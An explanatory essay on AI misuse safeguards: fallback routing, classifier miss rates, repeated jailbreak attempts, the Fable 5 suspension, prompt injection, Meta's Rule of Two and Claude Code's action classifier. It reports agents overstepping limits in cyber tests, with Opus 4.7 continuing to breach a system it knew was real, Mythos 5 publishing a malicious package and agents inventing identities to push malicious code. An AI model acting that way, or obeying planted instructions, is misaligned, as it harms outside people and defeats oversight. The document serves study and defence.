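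The change in risk also depends on what the gated model is compared with. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 provides no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8, which compares the release with a world in which the public has only the fallback model. In the worked example, 100 dangerous requests to the fallback model alone would do 4,000 units of harm. Offering the gated primary model raises this to 4,300, so the release adds 300 units, all from the five requests the gate misses.

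That is a reasonable way to assess one release, but it can mislead over several. If the fallback model's harm rises from 40 to 80, the fallback alone does 8,000 units of harm and the gated product does 8,100. The release appears to add only 100 units, a third of the earlier figure, although total harm has nearly doubled. A developer should report the total harm as well as the added harm.

### How safety cases turn test results into expected harm

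Units of harm are hard to estimate in practice. The most developed attempts to do so for misuse are *safety cases*, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes an *inability* case, the argument that a model can't do the dangerous thing, from a *control* case, the argument that safeguards stop people from misusing a model that can. Fallback routing needs some of each, because the developer has to show that the gate catches the dangerous requests and that the fallback model is either too weak to do much harm with them or well guarded itself.

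*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the calculation for a hypothetical developer. Threat experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to large-scale harm. The developer then pays a red team, people who attack a system to test it, to try to get answers to these requests despite the safeguards. The developer records how long each member takes and grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). Account bans would interrupt the red team constantly, so the developer measures separately how long a ban delays an attacker and adds that time afterwards.

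The developer then needs to know whether that much extra effort would put attackers off. Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk as:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

In this formula, a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. p(t) is the probability of success after an attacker has spent time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for one with the protected assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

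The red team's results enter through p(t). If an attacker makes Q requests a day and needs extra time E(r) to evade the safeguards for r requests, then:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker needs to make 40 requests to an AI assistant and makes two a day, which takes 20 days. If evading the assistant's safeguards takes another 15 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 35 as they would have had on day 20 without safeguards. An attacker who gives up on day 30 never reaches that point. In this model, safeguards reduce risk by delaying attackers long enough that some give up.

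Of these inputs, only E(r) comes from testing the safeguards. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and their chance of success without AI. They also use the results of capability tests to estimate the chance of success with an unprotected assistant and the rate of requests. An error in a or D changes the risk estimate in proportion, so if there are ten times as many attempts as the experts think, the risk is ten times as high. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its six assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values. One assumption is that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Another is that attempts are independent.

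The example also covers only beginners who have less than $30,000 and spend over two weeks on an attempt, which is a fairly narrow threat. In one simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit after somebody found a way round all the safeguards, so a developer who responded within a month would be in time. But that result depends on attacks being slow, and Clymer and colleagues leave harms that develop quickly as an open problem. Their approach probably works better for a long biological project than for a cyberattack that needs only a few good answers.

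The method needs a further change to describe fallback routing. Clymer and colleagues model classifiers that reject a request, so an attacker who can't evade them gets nothing. With Fable 5, that attacker gets an answer from Opus 4.8. The developer would therefore need another success curve for attackers who use only the fallback model, and making the classifiers slower to evade could not bring the risk below that curve. The grading scale would not need to change, because an answer from the fallback would score somewhere between 0 and 1.

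### How uncertain are the inputs?

Developers mostly don't estimate how much risk their safeguards remove. They test a model for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards if it crosses a threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) argues that this approach never measures risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it. The paper models nine kinds of cyberattack in terms of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. For one kind of attack, nine human experts estimated how AI would change each factor. For the other eight, language models simulating experts made the estimates, and a human expert checked them for implausible values.

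The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about probabilities. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the humans did, and the gap grew as the tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and say they published them partly so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree.

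This uncertainty may matter less when estimating a gate's effect. If the number of attackers and the damage per attack are the same whichever model answers, they appear in both hP and hF and cancel out of hF/hP. The percentage of harm that a gate removes is then easier to estimate than the amount that remains. However, Murray and colleagues' models suggest that AI affects all four factors. If a stronger model lets criminals attack larger companies, for example, the damage per attack will not cancel.

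The ratio of the two models' test scores can also overstate or understate how much risk a gate removes. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each stage. If an attacker must complete five stages, and is 80% as likely to complete each one with the fallback model as with the primary, the whole attack is about 33% as likely to succeed. A modest gap on a test of single skills, like the one on CyberGym, might therefore correspond to a larger gap in whole attacks. But the fallback's weakness at a stage matters less if the attacker has other ways to complete it, including help from a different developer's model.

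Anterola and colleagues also estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm, before counting any benefit to defenders. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a figure they take from California and New York law, a developer would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. That would be very hard to achieve with fallback routing. Opus 4.8's Firefox score is about 10% of Mythos 5's, so if harm followed that score, even a perfect gate would leave about 10% of the harm, and Opus 4.8's own safeguards would have to stop most of that.

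That target is only as reliable as the numbers behind it. The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the values for how much each kind of restricted access reduces harm, and they describe the 1.5% as illustrative. To replace their guesses, they say, auditors would need measurements such as how often attackers get past identity checks, evade monitoring or take over legitimate accounts. Auditors of fallback routing would also need to know how often the fallback model completes the tasks the gate sends it.

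Estimates for biology depend even more on judgement. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the same research, reports that the experts' forecasts fell back close to the original level when they assumed certain protective measures. Those measures included both compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and safeguards on the models, so the result doesn't show how much a gate alone would reduce the risk.

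Experts in a field are not always its best forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions about a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, came closer to the result than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the result, most participants in the forecasting study slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

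## Why do gates miss dangerous requests?

The gate in the worked example had a fixed catch rate of 95%. Developers partly choose that rate when they set the *cut-off score*, above which the classifier flags a request. No cut-off prevents every mistake, because some safe requests score higher than some dangerous ones. For example, a shop administrator's blunt request to test her own login page may score higher than an intruder's carefully worded one. Any cut-off low enough to flag his request would then also flag hers.

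A lower cut-off catches more dangerous requests but also diverts more safe ones. The table shows how large this trade-off can be for the million requests in the worked example, 100 of which are dangerous. It assumes that the classifier's raw scores, before they are converted to a number between 0 and 1, form two bell curves of equal width, one for safe requests and one for dangerous requests. The second row is the original gate, and the other rows change only the cut-off.

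| Cut-off | Share of safe requests flagged | Needless switches | Misses, out of 100 dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0.5% | about 5,000 | 13 |
| Original gate | 2% | about 20,000 | 5 |
| Lower | 5% | about 50,000 | 2 |
| Lower still | 10% | about 100,000 | 0.8 |

Moving from the first row to the second adds about 1,900 needless switches for each extra dangerous request caught, and moving from the third to the fourth adds about 40,000. The curves always overlap, so the gate catches every dangerous request only when it flags everything. A better classifier, whose curves are further apart, improves every row, but the developer still has to choose a row.

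Anthropic faced this trade-off in 2025 with an early prototype of its constitutional classifiers. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, the security company's founder, Katie Moussouris, quotes Anthropic as saying that the prototype "refused too many harmless queries" and took too much computing to run.

### What lies inside the safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The *prohibited* group covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. *High-risk dual use* covers work such as penetration testing and writing exploits (working attacks on a flaw). Anthropic wants Fable 5's gate to block both groups, but to block the second only until the company has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

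Most of the safety margin is in the next group, *low-risk dual use*. This group includes requests to scan publicly reachable systems or to find flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them. Debugging, reading logs and fixing known flaws count as *benign*, and the company regards any block there as probably a false alarm.

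The margin also helps protect against evasion. Anthropic describes a *jailbreak* as a technique that gets past a model's safeguards, and calls one "minor" if it only works on requests inside the margin. Those requests get past the gate, but they are very unlikely to be harmful, so they do not count as misses.

This works well as long as the requests just below the cut-off are mild. But a score measures how dangerous a request looks, so someone can reword a ransomware request to lower its score without making the ransomware any less harmful. A good enough disguise would lower the score by more than the whole margin.

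One of Anthropic's boundaries is hard to judge from the text of a request. The company wants the gate to block searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find, and to be more lenient with searches for flaws that are easier to find. But when a user submits a large program, nobody yet knows which kind of flaw it contains. The boundary also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

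At launch, Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. A gate that covers a whole subject is harder to fool, since an attacker must hide that a question is about biology, not just make it look harmless. But it also reroutes far more harmless requests, so Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules to specify in detail which harmless uses are exempt.

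### Where the misses come from

Some harmful requests are of a kind the gate isn't designed to detect. Anthropic's prohibited group includes emails that trick the reader into installing malware, but its cyber classifiers don't cover scams without malware, theft of cryptocurrency wallets, or ways to bypass CAPTCHAs. Anthropic covers some of these topics with separate classifiers and considers others harmless. Lowering the cut-off doesn't help catch requests on topics that no classifier covers.

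Dangerous work can also look exactly like ordinary research. Anthropic distinguishes a hired tester from an intruder by who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The text of a request is poor evidence of either, because an intruder can claim to own the system. The text may also show little about the model's tools and permissions, which can make the same words harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

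A user can divide a large task into small requests that each look mild. Within one conversation, the classifier can read the earlier turns, but it may take a while to recognise the pattern. In the ExploitBench runs, it took 27 turns on average. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks when it trained the cyber classifiers because it considers them the route to widespread abuse. If the user spreads the requests over several conversations or accounts, no single exchange contains the evidence. This is one reason Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, but searching those records can reveal the pattern only after the model has answered.

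Unfamiliar wording causes misses because a classifier learns from examples. Anthropic started with harmful cyber exchanges, altered them to resemble the kinds of jailbreak that worried it most, and then repeatedly added attacks that its own automated attackers produced. The classifier should do well on requests similar to these, but its score for a request unlike any of them is closer to a guess and could be too high or too low.

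People trying to evade a gate can exploit all of these weaknesses, and they choose their requests to do so. A catch rate measured on a fixed list of undisguised requests is therefore a poor guide to how often the gate will catch these people's requests. Anthropic calls a jailbreak *narrow* if it unlocks one specific harmful behaviour and *universal* if it unlocks a whole class of them.

The difference is large for an attack with many steps. If an attacker needs five separate answers and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that all five get through on the first try is about 1 in 3 million. A universal jailbreak gets all five through by the same method.

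### What repeated attempts do to a gate

Most attackers will not stop after one block. If a gate misses a share m of dangerous requests and each try is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n tries gets through is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If a gate misses 5% of dangerous requests and each try is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of getting at least one request through. After 14 tries, the chance is slightly above 50%.

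| Miss rate per try | 20 tries | 100 tries | 400 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 33% |

If a gate's miss rate falls from 5% to 1%, an attacker needs about five times as many tries to have the same chance of success. This helps if each try costs money or risks a ban, but it helps little if a program can make thousands of tries overnight.

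Repeated attempts are not independent in practice, which can help either the attacker or the developer. A classifier gives much the same score to the same text, so resending a blocked request unchanged achieves little. In the extreme case, a 5% miss rate means that the gate always misses 5% of requests and never misses the rest. The chance that at least one of twenty identical attempts gets through is then 5%, instead of the 64% it would be if the attempts were independent. The developer can also close the account long before the twentieth attempt.

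Attackers learn from each block. Moussouris points out that the presence or absence of a denial probably leaks information. Anthropic notifies users of every switch, which is fair to the shop administrator but also shows an attacker which version of a request failed. Once a technique works, the attacker can reuse or share it, so the next success is much easier than the first.

Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks with Fable 5 in up to 400 turns each. If every turn had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 1 in 7,800, and an attacker with 800 turns would complete almost 10% of the tasks. If instead the gate can be bypassed on only those 5% of tasks, doubling the turns to 800 would not raise the completion rate. The 5% figure is compatible with both explanations, but a curve showing how many tasks the attacker had completed after 50, 100, 200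 and 400 turns would help to distinguish them.

### How well did Fable 5's gate stand up to testing?

Before launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. Participants found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. This is good evidence that universal jailbreaks are not easy to find, but weaker evidence that they are very rare. If people found one per 1,000 hours on average, the chance of finding none in a 1,000-hour search would still be about 37%. At three per 1,000 hours, it would be about 5%. Twenty-five people working full time put in 1,000 hours in a week, and Fable 5 is available to far more people than that. The result also doesn't cover narrow jailbreaks.

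Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief initial testing window. This fell short of a complete universal jailbreak, and the other outside organisations that Anthropic engaged had found none on long agentic tasks by launch. Still, the AISI result deserves more weight than its brief mention suggests, because a specialist team made progress quickly and a well-funded attacker would have more time.

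Another external partner tested single requests for help with planning a cyberattack, developing exploits and evading a victim's defences. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests, whether the partner sent them plainly or combined them with any of 30 published jailbreak techniques. The partner found Fable 5's safeguards the most robust of any model it had tested, including Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But single-turn tests don't cover tasks that a user spreads over several messages, and developers can prepare most easily for published techniques.

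Anthropic's 400-turn test covers persistence better. The company had seen no successful jailbreak of the production system on tasks more complex and realistic than those in the test. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the combined effort of the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams at thousands of hours. In the system card, Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

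Public claims of a bypass need testing as well. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that after one researcher published examples, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained general information already available elsewhere. It also found no sign in recent usage that anybody had obtained dangerous content. Anthropic has the most to lose if the claims are true, but it is right to distinguish between a bypass and harm, because getting a model to answer doesn't always mean getting something harmful from it.

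### The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026

Within days of the launch, a dispute over this distinction took Fable 5 off the market. It began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the model's safeguards. They gave it open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but the researchers found another way to make it identify some of them. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

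*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) uses interviews with more than half a dozen people involved to reconstruct what happened next. Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including other developers'. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

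On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Decoder says the 90 minutes began after the written order, which arrived at about 5:20 p.m. Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the order, so the earlier time is more likely. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

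The order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required government approval before Anthropic could make either model available to users abroad or to any foreign national, even one living in the United States. US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreign national as exporting it, wherever that person is, so the restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

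The Amazon report may have been only part of the reason for the order. Fortune reported that officials were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released, after a disagreement over which foreign organisations could use Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, and said the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

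#### Was it a dangerous miss?

Anthropic tested weaker models on the examples in Amazon's report. Many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in the report. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only the safety margin and exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models.

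If that is right, the gate's failure to flag Amazon's requests added almost no risk, because flagged requests would have gone to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws. This means hP − hF in the earlier formula was close to zero.

Moussouris reached a similar view after reading the report at Anthropic's request. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic passage that Willison quoted. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the requests as ordinary defensive work, followed by several manual steps to produce scripts that test the repairs.

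Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that about 100 security professionals, including some from Google, Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so. Moussouris acknowledges that the colleagues who joined her had not yet read Amazon's report, so the letter is evidence about what other models can do, not about this finding.

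Administration officials disagreed, maintaining that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. The officials seem to have been judging what a bypass of such a strong model could extract, while Anthropic was judging what this technique had extracted from Fable 5.

Both concerns are reasonable, and Anthropic's comparison addresses the first much better than the second. Known and planted flaws make it easy to check whether a model has found something, but they are less suited to showing whether the same technique would help Fable 5 find a flaw that no other model can. To settle that, testers would have to try the technique on difficult flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 misses, and compare the results.

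#### The new classifier and its cost

According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say that all current models can be jailbroken in some way and that there is no known technical fix. To miss no dangerous requests, a gate would have to flag every request, so no version of Fable 5 worth selling could have met the officials' demand.

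The government eventually settled for less. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June, and that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models in time for access to begin returning on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier against the technique. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

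Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they are extraordinarily strong. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. The 99% figure applies only to the specific technique in Amazon's report, not to dangerous cyber requests in general or to variations designed to get past the new classifier.

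Herzog, who heads security at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, writes in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that its own red team worked with Anthropic on the improvements. AWS considers it most important to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research" with these models, and judges that the new version gives adversaries no significant new security capabilities.

The improvement also made the model less useful for ordinary programming. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This is expected when scores overlap. Amazon's requests resembled everyday repair work, so a classifier that blocks them will also block some of that work. Moussouris had warned before the change that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was wrong if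 she meant that no classifier could block it, but right about the effect on defenders. Luta Security complains that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most of the organisations now getting weaker answers will never qualify for Mythos.

Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase when it restored the model. Without that figure, outsiders can't work out how many harmless debugging requests the classifier diverts for each use of the technique it stops. They also can't judge whether diverting those requests was worth it to block something that Opus 4.8 could do anyway, according to Anthropic's own tests.

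## Can a gate see danger that lies in the setup and not in the request?

The gates described so far check text, but some danger comes from how the model is set up. Suppose the shop administrator asks an AI agent, a model that can use tools and take several steps on its own, to "summarise my inbox and reply". The risk depends on the agent's *configuration*, the whole setup the model runs in, including its instructions, tools, data, permissions and active safeguards.

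The agent can do little harm with read-only access to mail from her colleagues. It summarizes the mail and drafts replies in the chat window, and she decides what to send. The table adds one thing at a time to this setup, while her request stays the same.

| Setup | Worst likely result |
|---|---|
| Read-only access to colleagues' mail | A poor summary or a clumsy draft |
| The same, plus mail from strangers | A stranger's email distorts the summary or a draft |
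| The same, plus the shop's private files | Private figures turn up in a draft, where she can still catch them |
| The same, plus permission to send | The agent emails the private files to a stranger before she notices |

The danger in the last row comes from *prompt injection*, in which somebody plants instructions in material the model will read. A stranger might send an email telling the agent to collect the shop's accounts and forward them to an outside address. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a set of guidelines for developers, describes prompt injection as an unsolved weakness of all large language models.

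A gate that checks only her request gets the same five words in every row, so it must give the same answer each time. Anthropic's gates for Opus 5 and 5.5 would also check the stranger's email, but a polite instruction to forward some spreadsheets fits none of the categories in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.

Switching models would not help much either. If a leak would cost the shop $50,000 and the primary model obeys 1% of planted instructions, the expected harm is $500 per malicious email. A fallback model that obeyed half as often would still leave an expected harm of $250 per email, and a weaker model might well obey more often. Taking away the model's permission to send would remove nearly all the harm, whichever model answers.

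### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's rule works as a gate on the configuration. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The attack on the inbox needs all three properties, because the agent has to read the planted instruction, have access to something worth stealing and be able to send it out. Removing any one of them stops the attack. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session for part of it, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

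The administrator could therefore let the agent read mail only from senders she trusts, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after she approves the draft. Removing private data is less practical here because the inbox itself is private. An agent's properties can also change during a session; for example, it might search the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

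The rule's main advantage is that it depends on permissions, which software can enforce. If the developer has removed the agent's permission to send, a cleverly worded email can't restore it, even if the email would fool a classifier. In this respect the rule is closer to the Simplex architecture than fallback routing is.

The rule is also blunt, because many of the most useful agents need all three properties, such as a programming agent that reads web pages, works on private code and publishes changes. Meta acknowledges that human approval is disruptive or ineffective for some background tasks, and that a design that follows the rule can still fail if the user blindly confirms a warning. The rule doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions or the uplift an attacker gets from using an agent directly.

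A finer method is to give the agent only the permissions that each task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares classifiers that choose these permissions. One based on RoBERTa-large, a small language model, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku did so in 11%, but left more risk from unneeded permissions. Gates on configurations therefore face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as gates on requests.

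### Gates that judge actions

A gate can also judge an action when the agent attempts it. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code does this in *auto mode*, which replaces most requests for the user's approval with an automatic check. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check, because these actions either change nothing or are easy to review afterwards. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier that has two stages, like Anthropic's request-level gates. The first stage errs towards blocking, and the second reasons through whatever the first flags.

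The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier towards a bad decision. It also removes the results that tools return, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. If a web page contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier can still detect, without seeing the page, that the user didn't ask for this. However, the classifier can't always determine where the agent got a detail. If the agent tries to cancel a job by number, the classifier can't determine whether that number came from a search or the agent invented it.

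Anthropic measured false alarms on its employees' ordinary work. It measured misses on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| Test by Anthropic | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real unauthorised actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

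The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is only about nine misses, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Request-level gates have similar trouble with penetration testers.

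After a block, the same model continues with the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to the user, or ends the task if no user is available. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry, but a retry can also let a dangerous action through. With a 17% miss rate, at least one of three independent attempts would get through about 43% of the time, though real retries are not independent.

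#### Is the classifier better than a person?

Anthropic's answer in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is based mainly on a study of 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

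This is strong evidence that people approve prompts out of habit, a habit that also weakens the human approval Meta's rule relies on. It is weaker evidence about careful developers, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Outside testing also improved the classifier. The safety company Apollo Research shared attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, adding some attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Across the shared and unshared attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the improvement came from giving the classifier more information about the configuration. For instance, it now checks whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination, because a command that is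 routine for a private destination can leak code if the destination is public.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against the latest Claude models, so the gate had almost nothing to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol better show what an action gate can add. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review turned on. OpenAI has since released a new version of that review, which may perform differently.

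BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test, using the older Sonnet 4.6, with much less favourable results. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Some of the misses occurred because certain actions, such as edits inside the project, never reach the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among those that should have reached it. The test used 128 constructed scenarios and another Claude model as the main judge, so its figures don't describe ordinary use. They do suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has set the limits.

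### The misconfigured tests of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during safety tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) traces this to the setup. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they break into a simulated system to find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, everything was simulated and the models had no internet access. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

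Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found breaches in six. In four of them, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised that the system was real, but carried on. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. The last breach was by an internal research model, which stopped after concluding that its target was real.

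OpenAI (2026) reported a very similar incident at Irregular, in which one of its models attacked a real website that shared a name with a fictional target. When models from two developers make the same mistake in the same environment, the environment is probably the main cause.

Anthropic had run its models without their usual classifiers, and it claims that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. This is plausible, since Fable 5's gate flagged nearly every ExploitBench run. But a request-level gate would have flagged the exercise because the prompt was an instruction to attack something. The open connection that made the exercise dangerous appeared nowhere in the prompt, so the gate would also have flagged the same prompt in a properly sealed network, where the attack was harmless. Testers turn these gates off to measure what the model can do.

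Falling back to a weaker model would also have been poor protection. The models got in with basic techniques, and the most serious breach came from Opus 4.7, which is older than the usual fallback, Opus 4.8. An action gate would have had a better chance of stopping the breaches if it had a list of the test's addresses. A gate that relied on the prompt could have failed together with the model, because both would have worked from the same false premise that there was no internet access. This would be a correlated failure.

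The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in a cyber exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 such runs, with the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

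Several faults in the setup contributed. AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe they could not solve the task within its limits. But some agents broke the limits even with correct instructions, so better prompts alone would not have been enough. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and the disabled classifiers.

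With the classifiers on, a gate might well have blocked the malicious code, along with much of the legitimate exercise. It might have been worse at catching the messages to the maintainer, since Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover deception without malware. AISI's remedies mostly change the configuration: tighter network controls, live monitoring that can block actions outside the test, and a requirement to justify internet access each time.

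These incidents also expose a gap in the Rule of Two. An agent in a test environment can have properties A and C but no private data, and Meta says that a prompt injection would then have no meaningful impact. These tests involved no prompt injection, so they fall outside the rule's intended scope, but the agents had internet access and enough skill to reach other people's private data. A developer who applies the rule to a capable agent should count what it could break into as well as what it has permission to open.

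Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the newest of its three models stopped by itself, but it warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Later evidence is less encouraging. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### What a change of model leaves in place

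If the gate flags something halfway through an agent's task, switching models affects only the steps that follow. It doesn't recall emails the agent has already sent, and deleted files are lost unless somebody has a backup. The fallback model takes over the same conversation and can use the same connected mailbox and folders unless the software also changes the permissions.

Credentials can also remain usable after a model is replaced. A token, a code that gives software access to an account, usually works for anyone who holds it until it expires or somebody revokes it. During AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a token that another developer's agent had left in public view, so a fallback model could also use one stored in its own working folder.

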